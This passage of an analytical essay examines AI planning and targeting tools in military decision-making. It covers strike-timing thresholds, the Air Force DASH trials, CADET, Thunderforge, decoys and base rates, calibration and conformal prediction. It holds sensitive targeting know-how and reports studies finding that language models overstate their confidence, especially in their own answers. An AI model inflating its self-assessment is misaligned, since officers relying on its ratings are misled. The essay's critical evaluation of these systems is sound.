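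This holds only if the object is a missile. If it might be an airliner, doing nothing loses $H$ when it is a missile and nothing when it isn't, so the expected loss from doing nothing is $pH$, where $p$ is now the chance that it is a missile. The threshold becomes $L/(G+H+L)$. With the ship and the airliner both valued at 10, that is $10/21$, or 48%. The crew needs far more evidence when it is unsure what the object is than when it is unsure whether an interception will succeed, even though it has the same few seconds in both cases.

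A strike on a building is usually the opposite case. If nobody in the building poses an immediate threat, inaction does little harm and the threshold stays high. The building will also still be there tomorrow. If the opportunity fades over a day instead of twenty minutes, so that $D = e^{-t/1440}$, with $L = 5$ and the harm from an error not fading, the best moment to act is after about 55 minutes. By then the opportunity has lost only about 4% of its value to the delay, and the strike is worth 0.66, whereas against the fleeting target it was never worth making.

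The decision to attack a building can be urgent because a launcher inside may be about to fire, which increases the harm that inaction could cause, or because the intended target may be about to leave, which shortens the opportunity. Only the first reason lowers the threshold for attacking. The law of war still limits what a force may attack, however large the expected gain.

### Is the deadline real?

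The argument for an early answer assumes that waiting loses something, and people in an operations room can easily assume this without checking. Klein and colleagues recorded how quickly the fire officers decided separately from how much pressure they were under, since people may decide fast even when they don't have to. They judged that about 60% of the decision points involved an imminent loss of control or a threat to life, and at those points the deadline came from the fire. A headquarters that aims to approve fifty targets by evening has set its own deadline, though the fiftieth target may be no more urgent than the first.

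A chosen tempo isn't necessarily arbitrary, because a staff has limited time and may miss something urgent elsewhere if it spends an hour on one target. That risk depends on what other work is waiting, so it is a reason to put urgent cases first rather than to give every case the same two minutes. An officer can test a deadline by asking what will be different on the ground in ten minutes. If the answer is only that the staff will be behind schedule, the case for the deadline is weak.

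The other usual source of urgency is the enemy. Boyd's argument concerns the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and choosing a plan may be a small part of it. Suppose a brigade's cycle takes 100 minutes, including five to choose a plan. Software that cuts those five minutes to one shortens the cycle to 96 minutes, which is still slower than an enemy's 90-minute cycle. If the enemy needs three hours, the brigade was already faster and could have used the four minutes to check its plan. Speed also helps only relative to the enemy's, so if both sides halve their checking time, neither gains on the other and both make more mistakes.

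Faster planning need not produce worse plans. *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, an article in the US Army journal *Military Review*, describes Thunholm's comparison of the Swedish Army's version of the MDMP with a planning method based on Klein's work. The recognition method raised the tempo of planning by about 20%, which cuts planning time by roughly a sixth, and its plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. The Swedish Army then adopted a variant of the method.

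Waiting is also worth more when it brings new information. Suppose a recommendation has an 80% chance of being right and a mistake costs five times the gain. Acting now is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$. A drone can check the recommendation in ten minutes and gives the correct answer 90% of the time. If the staff acts only when the drone confirms the recommendation, it will act rightly in 72% of cases and wrongly in 2%. Ten minutes leave 61% of the opportunity under the earlier assumption, so the check is worth about

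$$0.61 \times 0.72 - 0.02 \times 5 \approx 0.34$$

Even with the time it takes, the check makes an option worth taking that the staff should otherwise refuse. But if the loss from a mistake is no larger than the gain from a success, acting now is worth 0.6 and waiting for the drone only about 0.42. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the drone reported within about three minutes.

### "Speed wins"

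The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, made speed the centre of its AI policy in a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026. In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered arrangements for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, including some for testing.

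The memo is mostly about how fast the military fields AI, not how fast an officer acts on a recommendation. A force could field a new model within a month and then spend all afternoon using it to check one plan, or it could spend five years testing a system that proposes targets every few seconds. Boyd's cycle and the firefighters' decisions are evidence about action in the middle of an emergency, so they provide very little evidence about whether a procurement office should skip a test.

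Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the policy measures success by how quickly the military adopts new technology, not by its reliability or performance. They fear that it will emphasize hitting targets quickly over the reasons for choosing them. Their first point is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he set a number of days for deployment and no minimum standard of accuracy.

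The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records a debate between two teams of Harvard students. One team argued, much as Patton did, that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow, because falling behind technologically is the greatest danger. The other replied that winning a race is not a strategy. Both teams agreed that fast development was crucial but disagreed about whether it was enough.

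The timing model also helps here, though with different inputs. Commercial models improve quickly, so a force that waits a year for a certificate may be using a much worse system than it could have had. But this disadvantage builds over months, so two extra weeks of testing would usually add little to it. The harm from an error is also larger than for a single decision, since a fault in a fielded model can recur in every headquarters that uses it. The threshold for acting is useful only with an estimate of $p$. If a new version arrives every few months, each one needs its own estimate, and a 30-day limit leaves little time to make it.

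One part of the memo does connect the two kinds of speed. Agent Network, one of its seven priority projects, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wants every priority project to report its "operational cycle-time" each month, as well as its speed of deployment. The memo doesn't define the term, but if it includes the time from a recommendation to an action, a project can improve its monthly figure by cutting the time officers spend checking. That time pressure would come from the reporting requirement rather than the enemy, and the figure wouldn't get worse if more of the recommendations were wrong.

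## How good were fast recommendations in trials?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that measured how fast planning software produced options and how many of them would work. Each time, software companies and some of the Air Force's own programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one narrow decision. Military personnel worked through simulated combat with and without such tools. Most were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. Nearly all the published figures come from the Air Force, which hopes to buy this kind of software.

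A battle manager makes the three decisions in order: what to do about an object of interest (strike it, rescue it, resupply it), which weapon or other asset to use, and what supporting actions the operation needs. The decisions come from a model the Air Force developed in 2022. It divides the direction of forces into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

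### More options, and more wrong ones

The Air Force's DASH-1 experiment, in April 2025, tested tools for deciding what to do. US and Canadian personnel went through one scenario unaided and then a similar but not identical one with the tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports the Air Force's initial analysis, which found that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team responsible, said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

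The crews had just practised on the first scenario when they met the second, so part of the gain may be due to practice. Practice alone is unlikely to have made anyone seven times faster, but a better design would have had half the crews start with the tools. The number of valid solutions also tripled, but this doesn't show that a larger share of the solutions was valid. If the error rate stayed the same, the number of invalid solutions tripled too.

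That became important in DASH-2, in July, when the task was to choose the best available weapon system for a target. The answer might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told reporters that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools produced options 400 times as fast. The operator's wait for options fell by a factor of 120.

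Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave a much smaller speedup, sixteenfold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He didn't explain the measure, but he may have been timing something else. A sixteenfold speedup would cut 16 minutes to one, which would make sense if the timing included a person reading the options and picking one.

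Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is too many for a person to read, so the tools ranked them by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the situation. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude was more cautious and said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that matches an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud.

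The two accounts are compatible, because people make mistakes too, but the same error rate produces far more errors when there are so many more options. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and at that rate 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A staff working at the pace Claude described would produce only about 11 options in an hour, valid or not. Neither Ohlund nor the Department of War said how often the option at the top of the list is valid, which is what an operator most needs to know.

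Ohlund said that a single fix to that company's algorithm would have raised its validity from about 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging for the programmers, but it also means that more than two-thirds of the tool's errors had the same cause, so when one of its options was wrong, the others would tend to be wrong too.

### 97% against 48%

The most quoted result comes from DASH-3, an experiment in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools to generate complete courses of action, and US, Canadian and British operators took part. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal, protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and, as in our example of the twelve fighters, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home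 base.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, published in January 2026, is the official account of the experiments. It is by Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved. The tools generated courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, and 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

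The professional planners got more than half their plans wrong, which would be alarming if they had been doing their normal work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their usual training and put them under pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned several services. Most of them knew air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The group included senior as well as junior people, as Ohlund says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, but seniority in air operations is of limited help with a problem like a drifting ship.

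The operators also had to work without their usual networks and performance data, which are classified. The organisers used unclassified approximations because clearing new software for the real networks might have taken months. People and tools received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, but the best tools did not. This advantage would probably carry over to war, where staffs also have to absorb unfamiliar material quickly.

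However, the winning tool's developers had first normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages into a form the software could use. The time of "under a minute" doesn't include this work, but the tool could still be faster with it included. If the preparation took two hours and served twenty problems, it would add six minutes to each, for a total of less than seven minutes compared with 19. But someone would have to redo at least some of the preparation whenever the data changed, which in a war may happen before the twentieth problem.

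The comparison also sets the best tool's 97% against a 48% that seems to describe the human operators as a group. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best operator, or the average tool with the average operator, but Henley gives no figure for the other tools. She also doesn't say how many plans lie behind either percentage. If the numbers are small, the best tool's score is likely to overstate how good it is. Suppose that six tools each produced 90% viable options, and that judges graded 30 options from each. The chance that at least one tool would score 29 or 30 out of 30, which is about 97% or better, is roughly 70%.

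None of this is likely to erase a gap of 49 percentage points, and the difference in speed is too large to be chance. DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat people at a complicated task that is new to them, but weak evidence about how it would compare with an experienced staff doing its own job. A commander would want that comparison before relying on the tool instead of the staff.

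### What "viable" meant, and who decided

Henley doesn't define "viable and tactically valid". An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, takes the phrase to mean that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the composition of the force. That is close to how "viable" has been used here so far, and a foolish plan can still be viable in that sense. "Tactically valid" presumably excludes the most foolish plans, but Henley doesn't say how bad a plan had to be to count as invalid.

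The 97% therefore can't be used as the chance of being right in the threshold for acting. The threshold depends on the chance that the action turns out well, and viability is only the chance that the force can carry it out. If four out of five viable plans achieved their purpose, the chance of success would be 78% and the odds about 3.5 to 1. Using 97% instead would give odds of about 32 to 1, enough to justify acting even if a mistake would do thirty times as much harm as a success would do good.

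First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical of the tools but changed her mind, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. She was describing how nearly finished those drafts were, not how accurate they were. A plan can be 80% finished and still pass a test of viability, so her remark doesn't contradict the 97%. It does suggest that the tools met the aspiration level for a draft, which is lower than the one for an order. Any comparison with the 19 minutes should include the time a person needs to finish the other 20%, since the human planners had presumably finished their plans.

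The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley doesn't report whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software, or whether they agreed with one another. Either could matter, because "tactically valid" leaves room for judgement, and evaluators' high or low expectations of software may affect their ratings.

### A blind test of an older program

An older experiment dealt with this problem properly. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) tested CADET, a program the US Army had funded since the 1990s. A commander supplies a sketch and a short statement of the plan, and CADET expands them into up to 500 detailed actions, with timings, routes, expected losses and likely enemy reactions. This took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop of the time. CADET is designed to satisfice. It has one procedure for expanding each type of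 task, so it hardly searches among alternatives, and its developers don't claim its plans are optimal.

Kott and colleagues tested CADET on five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, for which staffs had drawn up planning tables by hand. CADET produced its own tables from the same sketches, and a retired officer edited them, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries. To keep the judges from guessing which tables came from software, the researchers also made a disguised version of every table. They tidied the human tables to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's.

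Nine judges, all Army or Marine officers and most of them on active duty, each received four randomly assigned tables, each from a different scenario. Nobody told them how the tables had been produced. They graded the plans from 1 to 10, with 5 representing the typical quality of current practice. Kott and colleagues report the average grades for the undisguised tables and for each planner overall, from which the averages for the disguised tables can be estimated.

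| | Looked handmade | Looked machine-made | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff's plans | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET's plans | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The overall difference of 0.2 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2. Both sets of plans got higher grades when they looked machine-made, and the apparent gain from tidying the human plans was more than a point. With so few grades, that may also be chance, but it's a good reason to hide the origin of plans from graders.

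Kott and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that CADET saved time "without loss of quality". Nine judges each assessed four tables, and their 36 grades were so scattered that the test could easily have missed a true difference of a point in either direction. The evidence for the time saving is stronger, though it rests partly on estimates. CADET's tables took about 0.4 person-hours each, including 20 minutes of review. Nobody had recorded how long the original staffs took, but people familiar with such exercises estimated about 16 person-hours. That makes CADET about 40 times faster, not counting the time to enter the sketch.

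In a second experiment, two teams of eight officers at Fort Leavenworth worked through a whole planning cycle, one by hand and one with a set of tools that included CADET. The team with the tools finished much sooner and produced plans of comparable quality. Only one team used each method, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from differences between the officers.

CADET's plans were rated about as good as those of human staffs doing the work they had trained for, and the judges didn't know which plans were which. In DASH-3, by contrast, the machine won by 49 points. CADET is a much older kind of software, so its result doesn't show that today's tools would do no better. But CADET also had an easier job than the DASH-3 tools, because the commander had already chosen the strategy and a retired officer corrected the output.

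### What the trials left out

The tools in DASH-3 took their facts from a briefing pack, and the Air Force presumably judged their plans against the same pack. If so, the experiment could not detect whether poor data, such as an unreported strike on a runway, made the plans worse. War on the Rocks makes a similar point, that incomplete intelligence could lead to elegant but flawed plans that only an experienced planner would catch.

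Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false output) during DASH-3. The briefing pack may well have helped, because telling a model to base its answers on a small set of checked documents is known to reduce hallucination. The result is little evidence of how the tools would handle two contradictory reports, or a decoy that every sensor reports as a launcher.

Weather is a smaller example of the same limitation. Claude's example of a DASH-2 error was a failure to allow for cloud. Henley explains that the DASH-3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A program can easily account for a closed airfield, but it is harder to account for how cloud affects a particular weapon's sensor, and the 97% figure doesn't show that the developers had solved that problem.

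Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense describes an enemy that adapted to the DASH-3 plans. This could be the most important gap, because success rates in Huang and colleagues' simulations depended heavily on the opponent. Evaluators judged the plans as proposals, and as far as the two accounts show, nobody carried them out, even in simulation. According to Ohlund, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

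### The trials of 2026

The Air Force began joining the steps in May 2026, in a two-week experiment called MASH. Six companies and a military team built tools for all three of the 2025 decisions, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed the output of one company's tool to the next. Joining tools lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. With thirteen steps at 97% each, the chance that all are right is 67%. A later step might correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

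Few results have been published. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes a battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before and could now do five or six in that time. That comparison has the same weakness as DASH-1, since the team had had another week of practice. The operators also acted as the expert evaluators, and the developers sat behind them and fixed whatever they criticised. This is a sensible way to improve software but a poor way to measure it, because the tools end up fitted to the scenario and the evaluators. Henley doesn't report what share of the plans were viable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was "ongoing" but that early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

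Another DASH followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes the task as automating recommendations for action against targets and generating rapid courses of action. The laboratory's software measured each run as it happened, so figures presumably exist, but the account includes none for speed or accuracy. The scenarios became more demanding, with rules of engagement that changed during the run. Ohlund said the experiments were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and that game theory would remain part of them. The harder scenarios could begin to fill the gaps left by the 2025 trials if the Air Force publishes how often the plans were right.

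The Pentagon has gone ahead with deployment without such figures. War on the Rocks reports that it launched Agent Network, the battle-management project in Hegseth's memo, in June 2026. Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds. It is a separate programme from DASH, so the DASH results can't replace a test of it.

### The figure for Thunderforge

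Thunderforge is a planning system for US military headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is developing it with the American company Scale AI and other firms. Its intended functions include drafting operations plans and orders, wargaming courses of action automatically, and comparing their advantages and risks (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe.

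According to vendor material, Thunderforge makes mission analysis 36% faster. No independent test of that figure has turned up, and without one it's unclear whether "36% faster" means 36% less time or 36% more work in the same time, which would cut the time for a given task by only 26%. Mission analysis is also just one part of planning. If it takes 30% of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by about 11%. The figure also doesn't show whether the analysis was right.

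Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use its work on Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The report came out before that part of the exercise, so it includes no results. An exercise of this kind could test much of what DASH-3 left out if the simulated enemy is free to react and someone records which recommendations were wrong.

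## What goes wrong when the data are sparse or old?

The DASH-3 tools worked from a briefing pack that people had prepared. In a war, the data a planning program receives may be sparse, incomplete, out of date, unlike the cases it learned from, or planted by the enemy. Each of these problems misleads the program in a different way, and more data of the same kind fixes only the sparseness.

The staff with the twelve diverted fighters might use a program that estimates whether each airfield will still be usable in half an hour. The enemy has fired four salvoes at airfields so far, and three of them missed the runway. These four cases give an estimated miss rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Each further salvo narrows that range.

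Adding more records with the same columns doesn't help when a needed variable is missing. If the program's records cover runways but not fuel trucks, it may send the fighters to a field that can't refuel them. Old records fail because the world has changed. A survey from last spring may show a second runway that the owner has since built over.

Even when every record is accurate, a program can give bad recommendations if conditions differ from those in its data, a problem called distribution shift. The program may have learned from an earlier war, in which missiles were inaccurate and usually left enough runway to land on. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a formula for an aircraft's range as an example of older, rule-based software. The formula works just as well at an airfield nobody has used before, but a pattern learned from data may not.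 An image classifier that learned to find tanks in European winters may miss them in a desert.

Errors caused by deception are the hardest to remove by averaging. Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but an enemy chooses errors that all point the same way. If ten satellites photograph one good decoy, all ten images will appear to show a missile launcher. The remedy is to collect a different kind of observation, preferably one the enemy didn't expect, such as the depth of the vehicle's tracks.

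### Records that the force already holds

Some of the missing data are about a military's own forces. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), examined two jobs that decision support systems could do for the US military: resupplying artillery with ammunition and producing the daily plan for air strikes. It concluded that the main obstacle is access to data. The software is less of a problem, because parcel companies already run similar scheduling programs on a huge scale. The military's data exist, but they are often kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Artillery units' ammunition reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

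In one example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use. The program finds a squadron with two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Unless its database includes the pilots' qualifications, the program can't determine whether the plan is viable until someone asks the squadron. A program that satisfices could accept the plan immediately, because nothing in its records rules it out.

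Outdated copies of the target list are also dangerous. Planners keep much of the list in spreadsheets and slides, and security rules or poor communications often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an outdated copy may still send aircraft to bomb it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their argument on doctrine, published research and their own experience. The systems they propose don't exist yet, so nobody has measured how much they would improve plans. The lack of shared data is an old obstacle. A US defence review called for common data standards twenty years ago, and since then the military has become much better at sharing surveillance and the positions of its own units. It has made little progress with data on ammunition stocks, trucks and pilots' qualifications. Sharing that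 data would fill gaps in what the military knows about its own forces, but not about the enemy. An error in a single shared database would also reach every headquarters, with no conflicting copy to make anyone suspicious.

### Why war supplies so few examples

A program that learns from examples needs many cases with known outcomes. Wars between well-armed states are rare, and weapons and tactics change during them. The most important cases have the fewest precedents, and a new type of decoy has none when it first appears. Collecting examples of even common objects can take a lot of work. If 2% of the vehicles in a region are launchers, analysts have to label about 50,000 vehicles to find 1,000 launchers.

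Often nobody learns whether a recommendation was correct. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building contained. If a staff investigates only the objects its program flags, the launchers the program missed are never recorded as misses. The next version is then trained on records that make the current one look better than it is.

The public text that language models learn from is lopsided too. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared English-language news with recorded conflict events in 22 countries between 2020 and early 2026. The news database held 0.29 articles per event for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel.

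Synthetic data can fill some of these gaps. A simulator can draw a launcher in a thousand combinations of light, angle and dust, or calculate the fuel for flights that nobody has made. It can also produce rare combinations of events to check whether a planning program breaks its own constraints. But synthetic data contain only what the simulator's designers put in. Ten thousand simulated battles against one scripted enemy still test only one assumption about that enemy, which is why the success rates in Huang and colleagues' simulations changed so much with the opponent. A simulator also can't be used to estimate how common launchers are, because its designer sets that number.

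Exercises involve real staffs, radios and vehicles, so they can show how quickly units use fuel, how late their reports arrive and how often people misread those reports. However, the opposing side is usually friendly soldiers who follow safety rules on familiar ground. Exercise data are therefore better evidence about one's own force than about an enemy's.

### What a small test leaves open

Sparse data also make it hard to know how accurate a tool is. One that produces 29 adequate plans out of 30 scores 97%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 83% to 99.9%. The odds to compare with the threshold for acting could therefore be anywhere from about five to one to about a thousand to one. The same score could come from a tool that is safe to use for almost anything, or from one that an officer should ignore if a mistake would do six times as much harm as an adequate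 plan would do good.

A perfect score on a short test can mislead more. If a tool fails at a rate $f$, the chance that it gets through 20 independent trials without a failure is $(1-f)^{20}$. For $f = 14\%$ this is still about 5%, so 20 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate near 14%. When a mistake does twenty times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good, the tool's success rate has to exceed 95.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 62 trials in a row without a failure, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299.

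These figures assume that the trials are independent. The 6,000 solutions per tool in DASH-2 answered only about 20 problems, and solutions to the same problem share the same facts and often the same mistakes. If $N$ solutions come in groups of $m$, and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 solutions per problem and a modest correlation of 0.2, 6,000 solutions are worth about 99. A faster tool could generate millions more without raising that figure above 100, so testers would learn more from another twenty problems.

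### When true targets are rare

Imagine a program that scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It flags 95% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the other vehicles (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 launchers and 49 harmless vehicles, and the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is only

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\%$$

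Only 28% of the flagged vehicles are launchers, because harmless vehicles outnumber launchers by 49 to 1. An officer who hears that the program is "95% accurate" might expect the share to be close to 100%. Catching every launcher would raise it only to 29%, whereas raising the specificity to 99%, so that only 1% of harmless vehicles are flagged, would raise it to 66%.

A second check of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the share of flagged objects that are launchers from 28% to 88%, but it would miss about one more launcher. If the enemy adds 40 decoys that the program flags as often as real launchers, the share after the first check falls to 18%. If the decoys fool the second check equally well, it raises the share to only 32%, because it makes the same mistakes on decoys as the first check, even though it is as accurate as before on ordinary vehicles.

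### Two reports from one old source

Written reports can repeat each other's errors. Suppose a staff thinks a building is equally likely to be military or civilian. A report that is right 80% of the time lists it as military, which makes the odds four to one. A second, independent report of the same quality raises the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. If acting wrongly does five times as much harm as acting correctly does good, the two independent reports justify acting. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds stay at four to one, which is too low to act on.

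But if both reports draw on the same survey, the second adds nothing and the odds remain four to one, or a probability of 80%. A program that treats the reports as independent still returns 94%, and with five reports from that survey it would return 99.9%.

Age weakens the evidence further. If the survey is ten years old and 5% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, only about 60% of the buildings it correctly listed as military still are. If we ignore civilian buildings that became military, the chance that this one is military is $0.8 \times 0.6$, or about 48%. The building is therefore more likely civilian than military, although the staff's screen shows 94%.

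A map label, a database entry and an analyst's summary look like three pieces of evidence even when they all come from one source. To detect this, a system has to keep the original source of each record and the date when somebody last observed the site, not just the date when somebody last saved the file.

### Why a confidence score can fail

Many programs attach a confidence score to each answer. If a program is calibrated, predictions made with probability $p$ should be correct about $p$ of the time (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026, a study of medical advice from language models). An officer can compare a calibrated score directly with the threshold for acting.

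Calibration depends on the cases as well as the program. Developers might test the launcher detector on a set of pictures in which half the vehicles are launchers. If 95% of the vehicles it flags in that set are launchers, a score of 95% is calibrated. In a region where only 2% of vehicles are launchers, the score for flagged vehicles should be 28%, even though the program and the look of the vehicles are the same. A staff with a good estimate of the share of launchers in the region can correct the score with the arithmetic above.

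A change in how things look is harder to correct. A typical classifier divides 100% among the labels it learned, say launcher, lorry and bus. Given a picture of a farm's irrigation rig, it still has to divide 100% among those three, and it may put nearly all of it on "launcher" because of the long pipe. The score only compares how well the labels fit the picture, so it can be high even if the classifier was never trained on anything like the object. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and that militaries generally lack tools to alert operators when an AI output is more likely to be wrong.

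Developers can recalibrate a program by comparing its past scores with what turned out to be true. This requires known outcomes from the new conditions, which a force with sparse data lacks. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on data that differed from the training data, because good uncertainty estimates are especially useful there for telling users when not to trust an output.

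Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that the gap grew as questions became harder. If missing information also makes questions harder, confidence will be most inflated where the data are sparsest. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models' confidence hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers. They were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. Staff who ask a model to rate its own plan should therefore expect the rating to be too high.

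*WARBENCH* tested how missing and contradictory information affects the military recommendations of nine language models. It gave them 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, then deleted some of the sentences or replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the material missing, 0.74 with 40% missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions did more damage, cutting its score to 0.48 at the 40% level. The models tended to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. When facts about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers, without asking for more information or becoming more cautious.

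Some of this decline is unavoidable, because no planner can choose the right target if its description is missing. The researchers give no scores for human officers under the same conditions. The judges were three language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The researchers also placed the deletions and contradictions at random, while a real enemy would choose the ones most likely to ruin the plan. They call the recommendations "confidently flawed" but didn't measure the models' stated confidence, so we can't tell whether that confidence fell as information was removed.

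*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the opening days of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. It gave the models only what the public could have known at each of eleven moments over eight days. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political signals among many governments. They first expected the war to be contained quickly, then moved towards expecting a longer conflict as news came in. The study's 42 checkable questions all come from one week of one war, so they amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests.

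### Answers in sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, such as "launcher or decoy", instead of a single answer. Unlike an ordinary confidence score, it guarantees that the set contains the truth at least as often as the designer chooses, for example 95% of the time. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method makes no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

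A developer starts with $n$ past pictures whose contents are now known. Each gets an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the $k$-th as a cut-off, where $k$ is $0.95(n+1)$ rounded up. For a new picture, the set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. If the new picture is comparable with the old ones, its true label's score is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$, so the set includes that label at least 95% of the time.

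With 19 past pictures, $k$ is 19, and the cut-off is the highest of the past scores. A new score will exceed all 19 one time in twenty, so the correct label is included exactly 95% of the time. With 18 pictures, $k$ is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The method must then return every possible label, which always includes the correct one but doesn't help anyone choose. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 comparable cases.

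Nineteen pictures is the bare minimum. The 95% is an average over many possible batches of past pictures, and with only 19 pictures per batch, about one batch in twenty would give a true rate below 85%. The 95% is also an average over all kinds of object. If 2% of vehicles are launchers, a method could miss every launcher and still be right 98% of the time by including the right label for every other vehicle. The developer can prevent this by running the procedure on launchers alone, but that takes 19 known launchers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give such a guarantee for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

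The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones. If the past pictures come from Europe and the new ones from a desert, the sets may leave out the right answer far more than 5% of the time, yet look the same as before. One variant gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It works if the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, but no weighting can compensate for a decoy that appears in none of the past pictures.

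### Whether simple rules do better

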